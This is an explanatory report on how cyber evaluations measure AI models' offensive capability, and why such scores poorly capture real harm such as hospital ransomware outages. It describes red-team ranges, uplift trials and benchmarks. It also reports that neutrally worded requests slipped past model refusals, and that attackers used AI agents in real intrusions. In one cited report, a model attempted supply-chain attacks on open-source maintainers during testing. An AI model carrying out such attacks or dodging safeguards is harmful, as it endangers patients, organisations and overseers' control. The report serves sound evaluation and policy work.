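# Measuring the real-world consequences of AI-enabled cyberattacks

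## What cyber evaluations score and what counts as a consequence

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can attack or defend computer systems. AI developers, private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models. Most produce a capability score, usually the share of technical tasks the model completed. People outside the field tend to want to know instead whether attackers with such a model could close a hospital or cut off a town's water, and how bad that would be.

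A technical compromise is unauthorised access to, or control of, a computer system, whether or not it causes harm. A consequence is the resulting harm to people, services or the economy. Some compromises lead to months of cancelled operations, while others go unnoticed outside the IT department, so a score for achieving compromise is at best indirect evidence about harm.

### The main kinds of evaluation

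Question sets are the simplest kind of cyber evaluation. The evaluator asks a model about network protocols, cryptography, malware or methods of defence, and counts the correct answers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which classifies the evaluations in use, treats question sets as a measure of the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge. Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI said in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that many cyber evaluations took this form in 2023.

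Capture-the-flag puzzles come from human hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. Grading only requires comparing two strings, which is easy but gives no credit for partial progress, so some evaluators add checkpoints. Public puzzles have the drawback that competitors post solutions online, but they also provide a record of how well people did. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's own expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

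Other tests use real software and hardware, with flaws that nobody planted. The testing firm Irregular sets a concrete security objective for each challenge and reports the share of objectives that a model meets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top tier.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a many-step attack. AISI's "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Models are scored on how many steps they complete or on whether they complete the entire chain. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that by December 2026 two models had solved a much better defended range in every completed run. AISI also measures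 capability by the length of time of the tasks a model can finish alone. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, and reports that two later models exceeded the trend.

Human uplift studies estimate how much more an attacker achieves with an AI model than without it, a difference known as uplift. Researchers give one group of people the model and withhold it from another. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research organisation RAND with 157 participants. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained people. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant,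 and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

The trial used 2025 models, mostly as chat assistants, and its results soon became outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands themselves. Given prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge, the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

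### From compromise to harm

On 19 February 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC), which runs seven hospitals and 35 clinics. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the attackers compromised UMMC's network and electronic health records, and that UMMC then took all its systems offline as a precaution until it could check them.

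Within hours of losing its systems, UMMC closed every clinic and cancelled elective procedures. Staff worked for nine days without Wi-Fi or phone lines, using paper charts for the first time in some of their careers, and about 650 surgeries were delayed, according to Our Tupelo's *UMMC revenue tumbled after February cyberattack*.

The attack then disrupted patients' care. Insurance Journal (2026) described a 55-year-old man with lymphoma who drove three hours to Jackson for chemotherapy and found the centre shut. Our Tupelo's *Amid recovery from UMMC cyberattack, children with complex medical conditions miss necessary care* describes a nine-month-old boy with cancer who was due for a bone marrow test on the day of the attack. He had to wait for the result, which would determine whether he continued treatment or entered hospice care.

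A capability score covers only the start of this sequence. The final step of "The Last Ones" is control of the network, which in Mississippi came before any clinic closed. Capture-the-flag puzzles end even earlier, and Ghanem lists as one of their weaknesses that they do not test whether a model can cause real-world effects. Ranges can go somewhat further. Ghanem suggests emulating an industrial controller to see whether a model can affect it, but no people would depend on that machine. Ranges also leave out the victim's own choices, such as UMMC's decision to disconnect everything, which affected patients too.

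### Hazard, frequency and consequence

A risk assessor identifies a hazard, or something that could go wrong, then estimates how often it will happen and how much harm it will do. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems used these three steps to work out what a cyber evaluation measures. Choosing a capability to test identifies a hazard, and measuring how reliably the model performs the task provides part of the frequency estimate.

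The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. They are more likely to do so if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defences. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to give up access, shows why the estimate should include this step. Language models could write fluent phishing emails early on, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free provider of web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tentatively infer that writing the emails was never what limited phishing, but they acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

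They also carried one case through all three parts. They wrote 100 everyday technical requests of the kind an attacker might make to a chat assistant and tried them on three models from 2024 or earlier. The models complied with about 90% of the requests and answered roughly half correctly. Despite these rates, the researchers rated the risk moderate, because the help sped up known techniques but did not open new kinds of attack or enable complete beginners to carry one out. The judgement about beginners no longer holds, given what Sperisen and colleagues found with agents, but the method is still useful because it shows which judgement needs revising.

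### Why the same compromise can do very different harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judge the severity of an attack mainly by how capable and malicious the attackers are, whether AI gives them a new method, and how many more people can carry out attacks. Records of attacks on hospitals suggest that severity depends at least as much on the victim.

The best documented case is the 2021 attack on Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), traces the attack to an employee who opened a malicious spreadsheet on 18 March. The intruders moved through the network for eight weeks and set off their ransomware on 14 May. The HSE switched off all its IT systems, 31 of 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations that morning, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres.

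Six days later the attackers posted the decryption key, although the government had refused to pay. The HSE had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC judged it highly likely that without the key the service would have lost significant data and taken considerably longer to recover. Even with the key, recovery took until September. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, put it at 130 days, against an average of 70. PwC also noted that the attack could have been far worse, for instance if the intruders had targeted medical devices or destroyed data at scale. The state of the HSE's backups and the attackers' decision to release the key both affected how much care patients lost, but neither would change a model's score on a cyber range.

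Outages vary in length. UMMC resumed normal operations in under two weeks, but the University of Vermont Medical Center went without its electronic records for 28 days after an attack in 2020, according to News From The States. Preparation explains some of the difference, since a hospital with sound backups and practice working offline can keep treating patients while its technicians rebuild its systems.

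The harm from a cyberattack on a hospital also depends on what other care is nearby. AZ Monica, a general hospital in Antwerp, could transfer critically ill patients to other hospitals when it was attacked in January 2026 (ThaiCERT, *AZ Monica Hospital in Belgium Shuts Down Servers Following Cyberattack*, 2026). Brockton Hospital, attacked that April, sent ambulances elsewhere but cancelled scheduled cancer treatments (Security Boulevard, *Brockton Hospital cyberattack keeps downtime procedures in place as recovery continues*, 2026). UMMC is the only academic medical centre in its state (TechTarget, *UMMC reopens clinics following ransomware attack*, 2026), so patients who needed its specialists had fewer places to go. Diversion also puts a burden on the receiving hospitals, which take on extra patients. Harm to organisations that were not attacked is called spillover.

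A cyberattack can disrupt patient care even when the victim doesn't treat patients. Synnovis processes blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and a ransomware attack on the company on 3 June 2024 delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*.

### Units of harm

Deaths are the most serious consequence and the hardest to count. In June 2025, a year after the Synnovis attack, a London hospital trust disclosed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to one patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a death. Investigators can seldom attribute a death to a delay, so some researchers look for the effect in hospital mortality statistics.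 A death count also omits people who survived with lasting injuries. Although early reports had recorded no serious harm from the Synnovis attack, Infosecurity Magazine's *Patient Death Linked to NHS Cyber-Attack* reports 170 linked cases of patient harm, two of them severe.

Delayed care is easier to count. By late September 2024, the two most affected London trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). These totals give a routine check-up the same weight as a test that a cancer patient's treatment depends on. They also leave out people who never sought an appointment because they knew the system was down.

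Some counts include everyone who lost access to a service. The HSE serves about five million people, but most of them did not need a hospital in May 2021, and urgent care continued for many who did. This kind of count shows how many people an attack reached, but not how severely it affected them. It works better for water or electricity, which nearly everyone uses every day.

Measuring losses in money allows comparison across industries, but the figure depends heavily on whose losses are counted and over what period. UMMC's revenue for February 2026 was about $34.2 million below the expected $194.1 million, according to Ground News' *UMMC Revenue Fell 20% After Ransomware Attack Shut Clinics for Nine Days*. The centre has since rescheduled the cancelled appointments and surgeries, so some of that income should arrive later. The shortfall also excludes what patients lost in time, wages and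 health. Many of UMMC's patients cannot pay, so delays to their care barely affect its revenue.

The choice of unit can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds* reported that, when the PwC review came out, the head of the HSE said there was no indication that any patient had died because of the attack. Measured in confirmed deaths, the attack on one London laboratory company was worse than the HSE attack, which disrupted an entire national health service.

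### Marginal risk

Criminals were closing hospitals with ransomware before AI models could give them much help. In 2021, the attackers in Ireland used relatively well-known techniques and software. The relevant quantity for a new model is therefore marginal risk (the expected harm that AI adds to what would have happened anyway), not the total harm from ransomware.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's skills, money, access and tools to the rungs of a ladder. At the top is a gate, where a harmful outcome becomes feasible. A state intelligence service starts high on the ladder, so it may gain little from a model that helps a novice climb most of the way. The gate's height represents only how hard the outcome is to achieve, so a higher gate doesn't necessarily mean a more harmful outcome.

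Uplift is one part of marginal risk. If a model lets novices break into clinics' networks, the added harm depends on how many would try, how often they would succeed against real defences, what the clinics would lose, and whether more experienced gangs would have attacked them anyway. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore want evaluators to report baselines, meaning what attackers can already do without AI and with the tools they have.

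Control groups that don't use AI are getting harder to obtain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that people in a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours or see AI output in ordinary search results. Either would make the measured uplift too small. Evaluations can also overstate the harm from AI, because most cyber evaluations test only attack. Defenders have the same models, and as Sperisen and colleagues point out, a test without defenders leaves out whatever they gain. A large uplift for attackers could therefore add little harm if hospitals used AI to find and fix the same vulnerabilities first, and much more if they did not.

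## Capability thresholds and the argument that they miss real-world harm

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they consider severe and what they will do if a new model might pose one. OpenAI's framework and a California law both define severe risk by the deaths and financial damage that could result. But to decide whether a model poses such a risk through cyberattacks, companies measure the model's technical skill.

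### Consequences in the definition, capability in the test

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, sets a lower threshold: the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The law's clause on cyberattacks also requires the model to have acted without meaningful human oversight, so it would seem not to cover a gang that directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, however many patients the attack harmed.

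The hospital attacks described above fall well short of either threshold, even the one on Synnovis, which officials have linked to a death. Much of the harm from such attacks is delayed care and lost income, and it is unclear whether either would count as property damage.

Developers have to turn these definitions into something they can test. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if, among other conditions, it can find capability tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the law requires an estimate of the deaths or losses a given model would add, so how well the thresholds reflect real-world harm depends largely on how closely the tests follow it.

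*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why firms prefer to test capability. It compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold treats the computing power used in training as a proxy for danger. It is the easiest to measure, but more compute does not always mean more risk. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or severity of harm directly, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because estimates of future risk are uncertain. An outcome threshold is based on how far the model would help to bring about a harmful scenario, so it requires realistic and comprehensive scenarios. A capability threshold specifies a skill that could enable harm. Most firms chose this kind for cyber because capability is a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

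The table summarizes the thresholds that the Forum's members had in force in January 2026. The last column gives the harm, if any, that each threshold mentions.

| Company | What the model can do | Harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | None |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | Destruction, no amount |
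| Google DeepMind | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm | "Severe scale" |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected corporate network; exploit critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them; run fraud at scale | Widespread economic damage, for fraud only |
| Microsoft ("High" tier) | Help a low-to-medium-skilled attacker carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Disruption or destruction, including of critical infrastructure |
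| OpenAI ("Critical" tier) | Exploit many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets | None |

Only Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an amount of expected harm, and it does not specify that amount beyond "severe scale". The Forum classes Meta's thresholds as outcomes, but two of the three, a compromised network and a working exploit, are technical compromises. Only the third, damage from fraud, is a consequence that matters to a victim.

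Consequences play a larger part earlier, when a firm decides what to test. The Forum advises developers to start from the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and to study precedents such as NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. For each scenario, it recommends specifying the attacker, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It then advises building tests around the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that attackers find hardest and where a model's help would matter most. The estimated impact helps developers select the scenario but does not affect the score.

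The Forum finds that its members word their thresholds differently but have converged on two dangers. One is a model that enables people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that can run an entire attack without human help. Firms have not agreed on how much uplift is "significant" or "material", or on what counts as a well-defended target. Most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers, although the Forum acknowledges that well-resourced state groups may be able to do the greatest harm. It leaves open how to compare a model that helps one group mount a huge attack with one that helps many novices mount small ones. It also says it is unclear how test performance translates into risk.

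### The Zero Energy result

OpenAI's rating of its Astra models is the most prominent recent case of a company applying such a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders do not yet know about) for many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches that tier if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

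The rating affects what OpenAI does. When the company warned in August 2026 that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, it suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at that threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

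AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, provided outside evidence for the rating. The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route left by its builders for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

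GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Most headlines used the figures from GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses about the network, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

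Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get from the released versions. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra with its safeguards refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started with an intruder's foothold.

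The simulated company, Zero Energy, had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection or keep their access once noticed. Irregular did test evasion. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on its evasion challenges, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A real company with an alert security team might therefore hold out better than Zero Energy did.

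Other features of the range could have made the result too high or too low. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also a smaller network to work through. They also had no internet access. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving one range does not show the most that a model can do.

None of this undermines AISI's narrow use of the result. The institute concludes that it supports OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part about devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. A result from a range without a planted route is good evidence on that point, though the accidental head start weakens it somewhat.

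There is much less evidence about harm. AISI measured a technical compromise, and the invented company had no customers, patients or suppliers it could harm. The test also provides no information about how many attackers would use such a model or which victims they would choose.

The NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience at once. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that progress in frontier models changes the "risk calculus for all organisations". That is a sensible conclusion to draw from a capability result. If breaking into a hardened network can cost $168, a company has reason to improve its defences, whatever the average break-in costs victims. It would also need to know the consequences of break-ins to decide how much to spend or which systems to protect first.

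### A trial with human attackers

A cyber range shows what a model can do alone. The RAND uplift study by Aguirre and colleagues comes closer to measuring marginal risk, because half of its 157 participants formed a control group that worked without AI. AISI commissioned the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, all below the level of expert attackers, worked on challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

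Novices seemed to gain more in speed as well as in completions. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but the researchers could not rule out chance for these figures or for most of the others. The results are weak evidence of uplift, and they are even weaker evidence that there was none. Dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI left small groups, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

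Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skill and motivation to continue but did not improve their performance evenly across tasks. If the same holds outside the laboratory, AI could lead more people to attempt attacks without much improving their chances at the hard stages. A test that records only whether someone completed the whole chain would miss this effect.

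Safeguards also affected the outcome. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Measuring uplift with safeguards on is the right way to estimate the effect of a released product, but it underestimates the uplift for an attacker who uses a model without them. The Zero Energy tests, run with safeguards off, were closer to that case.

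Even an uplift study measures only a technical result, here success against a practice system. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat analysts build a shared database that relates AI misuse to malicious activity, which would help show what people do with such skills outside the laboratory.

### The case against inferring risk from scores

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote in January 2025, before any of these results, that many researchers were treating success on a technical task as direct evidence of risk. They see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a computer misclassifies them. The founding paper, from 2013, has more than 18,000 citations. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no well-documented case of an attacker using the field's mathematical methods to do harm through a deployed system. People who wanted to fool a camera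 used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

They count a score as partial evidence of how often attackers will use a model. But a benchmark task may be a poor substitute for the task an attacker really has. Their main example is fluent phishing emails. Language models seemed to meet every condition for adoption, yet adoption appeared low. Another possible reason is that scammers write crude messages on purpose, as Cormac Herley argued in 2012, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste no time on the rest. If Herley is right, researchers who measured how convincing the emails were tested the wrong skill.

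AI-written phishing emails also score low on two of the factors for impact. They don't make a new kind of attack possible, since people could already write phishing emails. They also don't bring in many new attackers, since the email is a small part of an operation that also needs infrastructure and expertise.

For their case study on chat assistants, Lukošiūtė and Swanda based the 100 requests on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each request had two versions, one that revealed the malicious purpose and one worded neutrally, such as a question about a bug in code. They ran each test five times on three models.

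| Model | Complied when the purpose was open | Complied with neutral wording | Answered correctly (neutral wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of an existing set of openly criminal prompts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that such sets make refusals look more effective than they are, because a careful attacker would not announce the crime. They also doubt that better refusals would help much, since many of the neutral requests have innocent uses.

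The researchers call their results preliminary and acknowledge the study's limits. The requests did not cover some stages of an attack, including the initial break-in and the movement from one machine to another. The researchers also graded many answers by searching for expected strings of text, which can mark a valid answer wrong.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda based their verdict of moderate risk on an assessment of each of their factors as well as these scores. The assistants made attackers somewhat faster and helped them learn, but did not cut costs sharply or allow attacks on many victims at once. Nothing suggested that they improved evasion. The assistants appealed to a wide range of attackers, including state groups, but they offered no new kind of attack, and users needed technical knowledge to benefit from them.

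Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote that they would worry more if a freely downloadable model without safety training did much better on their test, or if open-source tools automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Either would lower costs and make the capability widely accessible.

### Evidence of misuse in 2025 and 2026

Some of the harms they feared occurred within the year. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In November 2025 the company described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. In both cases the attackers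 used agents that ran commands themselves, rather than chat assistants like those in the case study.

Wider statistics took longer to change. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported that by September 2026 software makers had spent months issuing patches at record rates, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that the head of the NCSC had warned in early November that Britain could face an unprecedented rise in incidents, while experts still saw no matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

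The November announcements may be consistent with each other. AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays much the same if attackers use AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. In that case, the number of AI-assisted attacks overstates the marginal risk. Alternatively, the total may have begun to rise before the statistics reflected it.

The NCSC's account of these attacks matches the conditions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda set. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing. The verdict of January 2025 is therefore out of date on the cost, scale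 and accessibility of what attackers can use.

It has held up better on novelty. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already have obtained. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) likewise predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals. This may not last, because both Astra models did original security research on Zero Energy.

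The RAND trial also gives the judgement some support, because participants with AI access rarely completed a hard attack chain even though they used newer models than those in the case study. The judgement went out of date mainly because attackers moved to agents. However, even the best of this evidence concerns the frequency of attacks, not the harm they do. The NCSC's announcement is about the number and speed of attacks, and a rise in attacks on well-prepared companies could do less harm than a handful of attacks on hospitals.

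### The defence of capability scores

Capability scores have practical advantages over estimates of harm. Evaluators can repeat the same test on the next model, as AISI did with three models on Zero Energy, and a large difference between models is hard to dismiss. They can also test a model before its release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published its own assessment on 17 November. If OpenAI had waited for evidence from real attacks, its customers would have used the model for months before anyone could judge it.

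A developer also doesn't need to predict how attackers and their targets will behave in order to score a model. OpenAI can find out what its model does on a cyber range, but it has no special knowledge of which gangs will adopt the model or how often hospitals test their backups. If a threshold depended on such guesses, a company eager to release a model could choose reassuring ones.

In their case study, Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the requests correctly, and that finding still holds. Their estimate of the risk, which rested on assumptions about how attackers would use AI, needed revision within about a year.

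Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss a version of this defence. According to this version, nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test widely and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that risk frameworks are incomplete and expect that their own omits important factors. But they argue that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study, and that likely harm is a better guide to that choice than technical interest. They add that evaluators can avoid the criticism by stating clearly that a result concerns technical capability and disclaiming any wider conclusion about risk.

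AISI comes close to doing that with Zero Energy. Irregular went further, concluding from GPT-6 Astra's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities that its offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". The wording is cautious, but Irregular makes the inference that Lukošiūtė and Swanda object to, without estimating who would use the model or what they would damage.

Scores are also less useful in practice than in principle. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers give models different tools and prompts, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, so even a complete failure does not show that a model lacks a capability. Tests also become less informative as models improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time,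 but two models now solve it every time, so it is of little use for judging whether a third is more dangerous.

Capability scores also depend partly on guesses about attackers and victims. A firm that tests whether its model helps novices, or whether it can defeat a hardened corporate network, has decided which attackers and targets matter. Those decisions are easy to overlook because they come before the measurement. If the most harmful attack turned out to be a skilled state group's attack on a poorly defended water company, scores on many current tests would have little bearing on it.

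The defence does establish that capability scores are a reasonable trigger for precautions. If a model can take over a hardened network, a developer should not need a forecast of deaths before restricting access. The critics' argument is stronger when someone uses the scores to compare the sizes of risks, or to claim that one model is twice as dangerous as another. Those comparisons require estimates of what attackers and victims will do, which the research groups SaferAI and GovAI later tried to provide in risk models that connect AI capability to expected damage.

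Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recommend the more modest step of measuring an attack's economics alongside its success rate. Cost has the main advantages of a capability score, since evaluators can measure it before release and again on the next model. It is also directly relevant to adoption, because criminals who work for profit will care what a successful attack costs and what it earns.

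## Tests that score money or cost instead of success rate

Several cyber evaluations now report amounts of money alongside or instead of a success rate. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), which predates today's language models, proposed scoring security measures in dollars by the resource, labour and attack costs they involve. In tests of AI models, a dollar figure may be what a company pays for a bug report, what a thief could take or what an attacker would have to spend. These amounts are easy to confuse with the damage an attack does.

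### Pricing flaws by their bounties

A bug bounty is a payment from a software maker, or a fund acting on its behalf, to outsiders who report a security flaw. Some programmes also pay for the repair. *BountyBench* (2025) uses these payments to assign dollar values to tasks for AI agents. It contains 25 real software systems and 40 flaws that earned bounties of $10 to $30,485.

*BountyBench* has three types of task. In Detect, the agent has to find a flaw it hasn't been told about. In Exploit, it receives the full bug report and has to carry out the attack. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw. A completed Detect task earns the bounty for disclosure, and a completed Patch task earns the bounty for the fix, which averages about a quarter as much. Exploit tasks have no dollar value because bounty programmes pay for reports and repairs. The benchmark leaves out the harm an attack could do because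 it is "harder to quantify".

Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. The table gives the published results for eight of the ten agents, with the bounties they earned in brackets. Claude Code and Codex CLI are commercial coding tools, and the other five agents are models running in the researchers' own software.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.0% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% ($13,862) |
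| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% ($3,720) | 47.5% | 90.0% ($14,152) |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90.0% ($14,422) |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0.0% ($0) | 37.5% | 35.0% ($3,216) |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% ($0) | 55.0% | 50.0% ($4,420) |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% ($1,080) | 40.0% | 45.0% ($3,832) |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 60.0% ($11,285) |
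| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% ($125) | 37.5% | 50.0% ($4,318) |

Agents with the same success rate can have different bounty totals. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 each found one flaw, but Gemini's was worth more than eight times as much. But with so few finds, an agent's total depends heavily on which flaws it happened to find.

Together, the eight agents completed Detect tasks worth $9,700 and Patch tasks worth $69,508. These totals count a flaw once for every agent that succeeded on it, but a real programme would pay for it only once. Counting each bounty once reduces the totals to $5,825 for Detect and $14,793.50 for Patch. Even the lower Patch total assumes that maintainers would accept the patches, and *BountyBench* acknowledges that a patch may break other code or fix the flaw incompletely.

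The models tested date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Some later risk models use the benchmark's scores as an input.

### Counting what a thief could take

Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A flaw in one can let an outsider take that cryptocurrency directly. An evaluator can therefore copy the blockchain as it stood on a particular day, let an agent attack the copy, and measure how much it steals.

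Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this approach in SCONE-bench, which Anthropic published in December 2025. The benchmark consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent has an hour to attack each one, and succeeds if it makes a net gain of at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency. The researchers convert that gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack.

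Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models may have learned about many of these attacks in training, so a second count included only contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of those, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its own training data ended and taking $3.7 million.

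Every contract in the benchmark was known to be vulnerable, so the results left out the cost of searching for vulnerable contracts. To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which left an average profit of only $109 per exploit. The researchers call this a proof of concept that autonomous theft can be profitable.

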